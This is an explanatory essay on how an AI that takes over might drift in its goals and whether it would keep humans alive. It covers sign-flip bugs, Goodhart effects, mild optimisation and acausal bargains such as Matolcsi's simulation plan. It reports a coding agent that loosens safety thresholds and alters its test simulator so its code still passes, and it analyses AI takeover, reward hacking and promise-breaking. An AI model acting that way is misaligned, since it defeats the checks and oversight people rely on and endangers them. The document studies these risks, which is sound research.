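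Another participant thought that developers would notice a reversed goal and turn the system off, as OpenAI did. An AI that learned from scratch with a reversed objective would probably fail to learn anything useful, and the problem would show long before the AI was clever enough to hide it. This participant put the chance that such an AI would kill everyone before anyone noticed at less than one in a million. Someone else found the argument persuasive enough to lower an estimate of roughly 1 in 3,000 by a factor of ten, but no further, because an AI might learn faster than expected or its developers might be negligent. The participant who made the argument also conceded that the bug would be more plausible if developers inserted a goal into an AI that was already very capable.

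After a takeover, humans could no longer notice and correct a reversal. But the AI would have a strong reason to prevent one, because −V is the worst possible goal by the standards of V. Tomasik notes that error-correcting memory would protect against errors caused by cosmic rays, and that several teams could specify the goal independently to catch human mistakes.

### Keeping an AI away from the worst outcomes

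Yudkowsky has proposed a safeguard that does not depend on noticing the error. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he says an AI poses a hyperexistential risk if it would produce something worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any such design. An AI that maximises V fails this test, because a one-bit change to its description could make it maximise −V.

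Adding a decoy to the AI's goal might fix this. The AI would regard someone writing a certain meaningless number on paper as the worst possible event. If its goal were reversed, it would fill the universe with paper bearing that number, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail because the AI would realise that only its own goal could make the event a danger, and would leave the decoy out of any successor it built. Choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway might avoid this problem, but the AI would then need to care enough to prevent it without neglecting everything else.

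Yudkowsky prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the AI's goal. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. It would not need a full description of human values, and the people labelling its training examples could use the same "bad" label for death and anything worse. Reversing its goal would then not make it aim for torture. Yudkowsky thinks an AI can be kept far from the worst outcomes because they are a small target, whereas any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that would destroy it.

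A commenter on Arbital objected to the proposal, arguing that an AI that ranked death and worse fates equally would not care which of them people suffered, and would not help a severely ill person who begged to die. Another commenter doubted that an AI could learn what humans value without also learning what they hate, because finding out whether someone values being free of pain means comparing it with being in pain.

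In a related proposal, Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain safety checks. They think it is much easier to make an AI avoid causing vast suffering than to make it produce the best possible future.

These safeguards apply to the AI that developers build, but a long undirected drift could remove a fallback goal or create a new dislike of people. A powerful AI would also know what makes people suffer, even if its original goal did not refer to suffering.

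### How often drift would reach the shell

An AI that starts with alien goals, such as maximising paperclips, would almost never drift into the shell of near misses, even though near misses vastly outnumber hits. Suppose that goal space is a ball of radius 10 in 100 dimensions, with human values at the centre. Near misses, at a distance between 1 and 2 from the centre, then make up about one part in 10⁷⁰ of the space, and hits, at a distance below 1, make up one part in 10¹⁰⁰.

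The chance of a near miss is higher with fewer dimensions. In five dimensions, near misses outnumber hits by only 31 to 1 but make up about 0.03% of the space, so an AI that drifted for long enough could enter the shell of near misses many times.

The starting point matters just as much. Tomasik suggests, as a crude model, that an almost-right AI has human values plus random noise. An AI that began with a perfect copy of human values and then drifted would pick up such noise gradually, and it would have to cross the shell before it reached more distant goals. In the table above, the AI leaves the target at an error of 0.10 and leaves the shell at 0.20. The typical error in a simple random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps, so reaching 0.20 takes four times as many steps as reaching 0.10. The AI would therefore spend about three times as long in the shell as in the target.

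Reaching −V this way would be much harder. It is the point farthest from V on the STARC sphere, and a walk of small random steps is no more likely to reach it than to reach any other point.

Tomasik thinks random changes in human values are also somewhat dangerous, but less so than random changes in the values of an almost-right AI. Human brains are very similar, and he expects basic instincts, which an AI might lack, to prevent the worst changes. It is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as possible any time soon.

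### Ranking the outcomes

People with different ethical views can agree that the hostile future of SignFlip is the worst but still disagree about whether an almost-right future is better than an empty one. Sotala and Gloor use a simple scale on which a mainly happy life counts as +1, a life that never exists as 0, and a mainly unhappy life as −1. On this scale, an almost-right future is worse than an empty one if more than half of the lives in it are mainly unhappy.

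If an unhappy life counts w times as much as a happy one, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + w). For w = 9, the future is worse than an empty one if more than 10% of its lives are unhappy, and for w = 99 the threshold is 1%. If no amount of happiness can make up for torture, a single tortured person makes the future worse than an empty one.

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering equal weight, so they might accept astronomical numbers of unhappy lives in exchange for even more happy ones. Prioritarians think helping people matters more the worse off they are, which favours a higher w. Others think making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. They can strongly oppose killing everyone now alive and still see little loss in a universe that stays empty.

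People outside philosophy also judge some lives to be worse than no life. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered it worse than death to be unable to get out of bed or to depend on a feeding tube.

Gloor argues in *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) that extinction is not the main worry about AI for people who give priority to preventing suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* extends this concern about suffering to AIs that do exactly what people want, because present human values don't give priority to preventing suffering and a powerful AI could make that neglect permanent.

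These views also differ on whether drift makes things worse. Suppose an almost-right AI has filled the universe with minds, 10% of them miserable and the rest happy, and then drifts until its only goal is to make paperclips and replaces all the minds with paperclips. A classical utilitarian would regard this as an immense loss, but someone who gave suffering more than nine times the weight of happiness would regard it as an improvement.

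## How stronger optimisation shrinks the set of safe goals

The size of the survivable region depends on how strong the AI is, because a goal that is harmless in a weak AI can be deadly in a strong one. In the island example, the AI with the goal of having as many power stations as possible killed everyone because it could cover all the land. An AI with the same goal but only enough material for two thirds of the island would stop there, and the islanders would have both electricity and farmland.

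Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that know nothing about what humans want. One acts at random, as if an untrained neural network were moving its joints, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward function. It is dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the whole world.

The paper's more realistic example is a coding agent that an electricity company rewards for keeping outages rare and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change to the code accepted.

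### The extremal Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. The mildest is the regressional effect, in which choosing the option with the highest score also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The players will probably be better than average, but not by as much as their height suggests.

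The extremal Goodhart effect is more serious. It occurs when a correlation between two quantities that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values of one of them. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons this can happen. People may have fitted too simple a rule to the cases they had seen, such as a straight line to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as the relationship between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

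The law usually concerns a person who uses a measure as a stand-in for a goal. After a takeover, nobody would be using the AI's goal as a stand-in for human survival, but the mathematics would be the same, because the AI would push one quantity to an extreme while people's lives depended on another.

### Adding an error to the true goal

Suppose an AI maximises U = V + X, where V is how good an option is for humans and X is an error. It compares options whose V and X vary independently, and picks the one with the highest U. The result depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed, so values far from its average are extremely rare.

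The table below shows the approximate average V of the option that the AI picks. V follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The error is either normal or follows a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. Both errors have a variance of 0.75, so the correlation between U and V across all the options is 0.76 in both cases.

| Options compared | Normal error | Power-law error |
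|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.45 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 0.04 |

With ten options, normal and power-law errors are about equally harmless. With a million options, the largest V is about 5 and the largest normal error is about 4, so an option needs both a high V and a large error to come first. The largest power-law error is over 100, so the option with that error usually comes first regardless of its V, and the V of the top option is then close to average.

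Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this pattern holds in general. Suppose the AI accepts only options whose U exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. If the error is independent of V and has a light enough tail, the average V of the accepted options also rises without limit, provided V has no maximum. If the error is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V falls back to what it was before any selection.

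Optimisation can also make the score and the true goal negatively correlated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds this among the highest-scoring options when the true goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. An option that is bad for humans needs a larger error to reach the score threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error is likely to exceed it. The worst options above the threshold therefore tend to have the highest scores.

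El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that this limits how selective one can safely be. When the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, narrowing the choice beyond roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is less strict for some other distributions. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, stronger selection makes the score a better guide.

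They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user and underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, estimated user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version with the highest estimated satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539.

All these results except the simulation assume that the error is independent of the true goal, but the two are unlikely to be independent in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption, optimisation can do unlimited harm. In their example, the error has a heavier tail when the outcome is worse for humans, so selecting for extreme scores favours terrible outcomes.

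*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption. If the true goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the true goal still rises without limit, even when the two are correlated. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, the true goal falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because of the way the error depends on the goal. The weight of the tail is therefore not enough to predict how much harm optimisation will do.

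Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that learn to predict how people would rate a text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests but doesn't prove that the models' errors are light-tailed too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when language models are trained to score highly on such a network. Quality rises and then falls, and the fall is gentler with larger reward models and more data. But according to the paper, these results may not hold for systems powerful enough to manipulate the measure deliberately, which a dominant AI would be.

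### How a policy turns away from the true reward

The sum U = V + X treats options as a list, while Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation that accounts for how an agent moves from one policy to another. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. Each corner corresponds to a policy that never acts at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it gets.

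A walk across a field shows what happens when an agent follows the wrong direction. Suppose the true reward is how far east the walker gets, while the proxy reward points 30 degrees east of north, 60 degrees away from the true direction. The walker starts in the middle of the field and goes 2 kilometres in the proxy's direction, which takes them 1 kilometre east. They then reach a fence that runs 30 degrees west of north. The walker follows it because each kilometre still earns half a kilometre of proxy reward, but it also takes them half a kilometre west. After 4 kilometres along the fence, they are 1 kilometre west of where they started.

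The fence is a face of the polytope. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the polytope, the first stretch always improves the true reward. At each face the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the steepest path, each stretch gains less proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. The path therefore points further and further from the proxy as the agent optimises harder, and the risk grows that a turn will lower the true reward.

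Researchers tested how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds, with up to 512 states. For each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly, from an agent that acted almost at random to one that was close to optimal for that proxy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

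The 19.3% figure is not the share of goals that are dangerous, because it counts small falls in the true reward as well as large ones and leaves out proxies that lowered it from the start. Most of the proxies also contained some of the true reward, whereas a goal that had drifted for a long time might contain none.

### Goals that leave something out

An AI's goal may also ignore some of the things that people need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a model in which humans care about several features of the world, but the AI's goal covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, more of one feature means less of another. If the AI settles on a final state, every feature missing from its goal ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could reduce that feature further to increase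 one in its goal.

In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four features can't sum to more than 100. People do best when each feature is at 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero and the system weighs revenue and engagement quality equally but ignores the other two, it will raise the first two to about 7.1 each and reduce diversity and well-being to zero, for a total of about 14.

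That loss is moderate because the ignored features can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if those features can fall far enough, optimising any fixed goal that leaves out a feature eventually makes people worse off by any chosen amount. The theorem also requires that a big enough change to the world in any direction be either impossible or bad for people. Diminishing returns can ensure this, because gaining more of one good thing eventually stops making up for the loss of another.

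Human survival depends on air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, so a goal that ignores all three fits the theorem well. But the theorem covers only goals that ignore a feature completely, so it doesn't apply to an AI that gives every human need a small positive weight. Such an AI might or might not spare people, depending on how much it gains from additional resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest making the AI leave the ignored features as they are, or letting humans revise its goal at regular intervals. The second remedy works only if the AI changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them correct it, and it would do neither after a takeover.

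### When value is fragile

Carlsmith sketches how extremal Goodhart might support the claim that value is fragile, but doesn't try to settle whether the claim is true. The general claim is that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very hard will be nearly worthless to the other. This differs from the claim that people who start with slightly different views would end up further apart after long reflection. Their views might converge even if value is fragile, and then fragility would not make the future one of them optimised worthless to the other.

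Carlsmith reconstructs an argument that begins with a goal that is slightly wrong but matches the true one across familiar outcomes. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger space of outcomes, where the two goals no longer match. Knowing that an outcome is the best possible by the wrong goal then gives no information about how good it is by the true one, so we should expect it to be as good as a random outcome, and a random arrangement of matter would contain no people.

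This conclusion resembles the heavy-tailed result of Kwa and colleagues, in which the true goal returns to its average. But their average is over the options the AI started with, so it is harmless if those are a chatbot's ordinary actions, and deadly only if most of the options leave nobody alive. Carlsmith also points out that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the two goals stop matching.

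Carlsmith's main challenge is that the argument doesn't limit which differences in values it covers, so it should apply between humans too. Classical utilitarians and utilitarians who care only about reducing suffering agree in most everyday cases, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to Bay Area train lines that run together through the centre and end up on opposite sides of the map. If small differences were always fatal, most people would be as dangerous to one another as paperclip maximisers. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that, so the argument must be missing a condition.

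Whether a goal is safe could depend on how hard the agent optimises for it. A paperclip maximiser's goal is so far from human values that even a moderate effort to achieve it produces little that people want. In most situations, an AI with slightly distorted ideas of helpfulness and honesty would do what a truly helpful and honest AI would do. The difference would show only if it searched far outside those situations. The paperclip maximiser is therefore a fair example of an AI that has drifted a long way, but a misleading one for an AI whose values are only slightly off.

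Competition among several AIs might not help much. If each took part of the universe and maximised its own slightly wrong goal there, the universe would be filled with paperclips, staples and drawing pins instead of just paperclips. The AIs might also agree to pursue a single combined goal, and so act like one maximiser. Humans would do better if some of the AIs wanted to leave others a territory of their own, but competition alone doesn't give AIs that goal.

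Some goals stay harmless however much power the agent has. An AI that wants at least one paperclip needs almost nothing to be satisfied, although its goal is described in nearly the same words as a paperclip maximiser's. Carlsmith suggests that AIs might have satiable values of this kind. An AI that cares a little about how things go by human standards might also be safe, because optimising harder would also make it better at serving that concern. But its other aims could still take priority, just as a person who would like to be kind to every ant may have so many other priorities that the ants never benefit.

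A further reply is that Goodhart failures happen because a goal generalises badly, not because it is only approximately right. The 2ε guarantee implies that maximising a goal close to human values on every possible outcome loses little, however powerful the AI is, so a catastrophe requires a goal that is badly wrong on some outcome. A goal that seems close to human values is dangerous when it matches them on the outcomes people have seen but differs greatly on outcomes that only a powerful AI could reach. Drift is therefore safe at any level of power if it is small on all outcomes, but testing on familiar outcomes could not establish that.

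### Safe goals as power grows

In a simple model, a goal gives every outcome an independent random score, and the AI brings about the highest-scoring outcome it can reach. Each reachable outcome is equally likely to score highest, so the share of goals that are safe equals the share of reachable outcomes in which people are alive.

A weak AI might be able to reach 1,000 outcomes, with people alive in 999 of them, so 99.9% of goals are safe. New technology then lets it reach a million more, and people are alive in only 1,000 of those. People now survive in 1,999 of the 1,001,000 outcomes, so the share of safe goals falls to 0.2% even though the goals themselves haven't changed. Random drift that would nearly always have left the weak AI with a safe goal would now nearly always leave it with a deadly one.

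The model exaggerates this effect because it treats the scores of different outcomes as independent, and under real goals they aren't. Under a goal of valuing living things for their own sake, a huge number of outcomes with people in them would score well. The numbers of outcomes are also invented and depend on how finely one divides the possible futures, just as the share of safe goals depends on the measure.

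More power can also make some goals safer. As an AI gains resources, keeping people alive takes a smaller share of them, so an AI whose goal has diminishing returns may spare people it would once have sacrificed. For such goals, the most dangerous stage may be the middle one, when the AI is strong enough to kill everyone but still badly needs the resources people use. An AI with an open-ended goal and no concern for people stays dangerous however powerful it becomes, because even a tiny gain is a reason to use those resources.

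### What mild optimisation would change

A powerful AI could also pursue its goal without using all its power. Mild optimisation is any way of pursuing a goal without looking for the best possible option. *Embedded Agency* says this might help because typical options avoid the extremal Goodhart effect, and optimising too hard leads away from typical options.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits of information a designer can give about the true reward, some proxy within that limit will make people better off than they were at the start, if the agent optimises it gently enough. The main condition is that some of the best policies available without any information would turn out better than others. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and degree of gentleness exist, but a designer still has to find them.

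Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the agent should stop once its gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. In the field, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is about 0.87. The gain is 1 on open ground and 0.5 along the fence, so the walker stops at the fence, 1 kilometre east of the start. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle, and most of those would have risen if the agent had continued.

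The rule would leave an AI whose goals have drifted far from human values almost no room to act. If its goal has a cosine similarity of 0.03 with human values, the angle between them is about 88 degrees, and the AI would have to stop as soon as a boundary deflected it by more than 2 degrees.

Another form of mild optimisation works for any goal. Suppose an AI ranks a collection of ordinary actions by its goal and picks one at random from the top 1%. If one in a million ordinary actions would kill everyone, then at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% would, even if the AI wanted everyone dead. Humans would then survive a single choice under nearly every goal.

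The type of limit placed on optimisation matters. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with a divergence close to zero, without doing any better on the true goal. It only has to take an extremely rewarding action slightly more often. Raising the probability of an action from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds about as much divergence as making a fair coin land heads 60% of the time. Choosing from the top 1% of actions instead could raise that probability to at most one in ten billion.

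A high threshold can also undo the benefit of mild optimisation. If an AI accepts any option scoring above some level, and that level is high enough, only extreme options pass. Kwa and colleagues use this kind of agent to model strong optimisation.

After a takeover, the AI itself would have to keep any such limit in place. Under premise 4 of the drift argument, the AI stays capable and effectively pursues its current goal. A mild optimiser could do this while posing much less danger than a maximiser, but drift could make the AI less mild, just as it could change its goal. The ordinary actions might also become more dangerous, since an AI that runs a solar system may routinely do things that could wipe out a planet. Even if its mildness never changed, small risks would add up. If each choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the chance of this happening at some point in 10,000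 independent choices would be about 63%.

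## Reasons an AI with alien goals might keep humans alive

A paperclip maximiser places no value on people, but it would keep them alive if it expected to get more paperclips that way. For example, it would have a reason to spare people if it expected to meet aliens who will trade for living humans, but would lack that reason if it expected the rest of the universe to be empty. Whether it would spare them also depends on how it makes decisions, since only some agents would bargain with others they can never meet.

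The survivable region therefore consists of combinations of a goal, a set of beliefs and a way of making decisions. Under Premise 5, goals outside the human-compatible share are fatal, but whether this is true of a given goal can depend on the AI's beliefs. A reason for sparing people can also persist as the AI's goals drift, if sparing them helps achieve almost any goal.

### Human labour

An AI that has just taken over may still need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories. Greenblatt adds, in notes for Redwood Research, that killing fewer people could help it keep human allies for a while. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses bees to show that a far stronger species can protect a weaker one out of self-interest. People could wipe out bees, which can be a nuisance, but have a reason to protect them because bees pollinate plants.

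Soares gives a less encouraging example in *But why would the AI kill us?* The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the rest survive because some people enjoy having them. Cows are still useful partly because nobody can turn their parts into something better. Soares expects a capable AI to replace people once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners or into machines it doesn't have to pay, since even a person who works for nothing needs food, air and space.

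The AI might promise its workers a safe retirement. But according to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, it would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it.

An AI that needed human labour would have a reason to keep those workers alive until machines could do their work. Drift would hardly weaken this reason, because an AI needs someone or something to generate its electricity whatever its goal is, but automation would probably remove the reason long before the AI's goals had drifted far.

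### Knowledge about evolved minds

One commenter on Soares's essay objected that it left out the value of humans for science and trade. Humans may be the only technological species the AI has observed, so studying them could help it predict what other civilisations are like. An AI that expected to meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, might use a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive for this purpose.

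Research doesn't require a living Earth, though. Brain scans and historical records might contain most of what the AI wanted to know, and it could run the scans as often as it liked. The AI might therefore keep only stored minds or a small group of test subjects, and some experiments could be worse for them than death. Information is useful for many goals, so the AI might still want to study humans after its goals changed, but this interest would end once it had learned enough. It would then keep the scans only if it had another use for them, such as selling them.

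### Selling humans to aliens

Soares accepts that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. A reader of his essay pointed out that there could be many alien civilisations, so one might want humans even if the average one did not.

The wait for a buyer could be long. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that the nearest aliens who are expanding through space are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have taken Earth. If they and the AI both set out today at nearly the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. In that time the AI's goal might change from paperclips to staples and then to something else. Under each new goal, it would still have a use for whatever the aliens paid, but if it ever expected no buyers, or wanted humans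 gone, it could delete every scan.

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes estimated a 5 to 10% chance that aliens would give the AI a reason to keep humans, whether or not they met it. The commenter thought alien buyers would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for losing them. Soares warns that buyers might also alter people to suit their tastes. If copies satisfied the buyers, the AI would need to keep only stored minds. It would keep a reserve or a living Earth only if they paid enough extra for the originals.

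### Soares's reasons to kill

Soares weighs these benefits against the resources that people use and the danger that they will build a rival AI. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times the energy that the same area collects from a day's sunlight. By that estimate, burning all of it would give the AI only about ten days' worth of Earth's sunlight. But the AI would get that energy all at once, and the faster start could let its probes reach more galaxies.

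Christiano, commenting on the same essay, thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die is a war between AIs. AIs as a group gain almost nothing in the long run by expanding a few days sooner, but a single AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals can take a much larger share. That AI might seize resources that people need, even if it would have spared people in peacetime.

These reasons to kill are strongest around the takeover. An AI that had spread to other galaxies would have little to fear from people on one planet and little use for their sunlight. But by then human labour would have lost its value, and buyers might still be millions of years away. Until it met them, an AI with no interest in people might have no reason to spare them except its expectations about distant agents.

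### Bargains with agents the AI can never meet

An AI might also spare people because of agents it can never contact. Whether that makes sense depends on a dispute about rational choice, often illustrated with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a box if it expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the player to also take a second box containing $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, in a version where both boxes are transparent, taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking only the first. Yet almost everyone who takes only the first box leaves with a million dollars, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, so it recommends taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory recommends taking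 one, because agents who choose that way end up richer.

A choice can also be evidence of what similar agents will choose. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes an election that one candidate wins by 50,833 votes to 50,220, so one more vote would not change the result. But suppose 614 of the loser's supporters stayed home because they all reasoned this way. If one of them had reasoned differently and voted, the others probably would have too, and their candidate would have won.

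The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has developed a similar idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), for a universe so large that it contains many agents who reason alike but want different things. If one of them uses a few of its resources to advance the others' goals, this is evidence that they are doing the same for its goals. Christiano thinks ECL is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

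Humans the AI had already defeated would have nothing to offer in an exchange based on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), so they would benefit only if powerful agents elsewhere cared about beings like them. At best, ECL might lead the AI to keep some humans in a reserve or as uploads. This motive depends on how the AI reasons, so it could survive any change in the AI's goals, but it would end if drift altered that reasoning.

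An unaligned AI might spare humans as part of an acausal trade, a bargain between two agents who can never affect each other. Each helps the other because it predicts that the other will help only if it does. The AI's possible partners include other versions of humanity. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality keeps splitting into branches where different things happen. Humans may build an aligned AI in some branches and lose control to an unaligned one in others. Humans who kept control could then reward unaligned AIs for sparing people in the other branches.

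### Matolcsi's proposal

Matolcsi turns this into a plan that uses simulations.

1. Humans who have built an aligned superintelligence, and spread through much of the universe, simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over the world. If computers can't manage this, the humans use real planets under a fake sky.
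2. An unaligned AI takes over a simulated world. To pass the test, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, avoid harming people any further, and rewrite its own code so that they can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real.
3. The simulators check that the AI's commitment will hold. If it will, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets.
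4. If the AI harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it. The best it can then expect is a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Suppose it assigns probability p to being in one, and sparing people gains it ten planets if it is and loses it one planet if it isn't. Sparing them is worthwhile if 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). A paperclip maximiser would therefore let people live if it put the probability at 20%, but not if it put it at 5%.

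Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which calls it anthropic capture. Matolcsi published the plan partly so that a future AI would find it and consider such simulations more likely.

He would give the AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, with a deduction for each person killed in the takeover, and up to ten more for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. He would give only two if the AI left just some people alive and free, or kept everyone only as uploads. These amounts are illustrative, because sparing people might delay the AI's expansion and lose it far more than one planet. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, and he thinks enough people would contribute to raise ten times that.

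An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish a limited task, might accept a deal that demanded more of it. Matolcsi would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared them, and give it at most 25% if it refused to cooperate. But such an AI might do better by keeping the universe, simulating its own early life many times and letting every copy survive. Greenblatt pointed out that other civilisations could make it competing offers.

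AIs with the same goal could respond to the plan differently. An AI that considers only whether it is probably in a simulation would be swayed by a million simulations that each gave it ten planets. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality would care only about the total reward, so one simulation that gave it ten million planets would work just as well. A third AI might dismiss the idea and kill everyone, a possibility that Matolcsi takes seriously.

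### What the winners could afford

Soares's replies to the proposal focus on the AI that cares about all of reality. In his view, neither the simulations nor their number would matter to such an AI, which would ask whether humans had enough to offer in the branches where they won.

Let s be the share of branches in which the humans win, and f the share of their resources that they pay. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing people. If unaligned AIs control all the other branches and value resources equally everywhere, the trade is worthwhile for them when

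s × f > (1 − s) × c.

With Greenblatt's rough costs of a billionth for Earth and a trillionth for uploads, the humans would have to pay at least these shares:

| Branches in which humans win | To save Earth | To save uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 billion | more than they have | 1 in 100 |

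Soares thinks the share of branches in which humanity wins may be far lower still. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without believing that it wins in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be almost certain even though we don't know what it is. If winning would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, humans would win in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Only about 10²² stars are within reach, so even if the winners traded away all of them, they could not secure one star for each losing branch.

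Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that chance must change the outcome more often than this. A quantum event decades ago could have prevented Soares from being born. If his work lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, events of that kind must change the outcome in far more than one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares answered that his figure was only the threshold for buying a star, and that he had meant people who could already hear the AI's factories coming. He agreed that 75 such events would very likely be enough if they could begin 50 years earlier. But if humans won in only one branch in ten billion, they could buy uploads but not Earth, according to the table.

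Looking further back in history adds winning branches, but Soares argues that the winners would then be less like us and have many more doomed populations to save. They might also prefer to use their resources at home. He guesses that one large universe of flourishing people is worth more than twice as much as two small ones, and notes that the winners could simulate lost people themselves without giving an AI anything in return. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible and would rather fill the extra planets with happy people. But a small minority who cared more about saving families like their own could provide the resources for the trade. Matolcsi has the better argument here if such a minority exists and controls enough resources.

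### Insurance among civilisations

Greenblatt suggested that civilisations could insure one another. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and each agrees to use some of its resources to save the others' people if it keeps control. A planet's people would then die only if all three planets lost control, so their chance of survival would rise from 50% to 87.5%.

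Soares objected that the failures would be strongly correlated. If aligning an AI is equally hard everywhere, the three planets may all succeed or all fail, in which case the insurance adds nothing. More competent civilisations might also refuse to join, just as nobody would share a cancer policy with a lifelong smoker who already had a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that civilisations could agree before they knew how competent they were. Even if alignment proved very difficult, he expected more than one in 1,000 civilisations like ours to keep control. If only one in 1,000 did, the winners could save every Earth using about a millionth of their resources.

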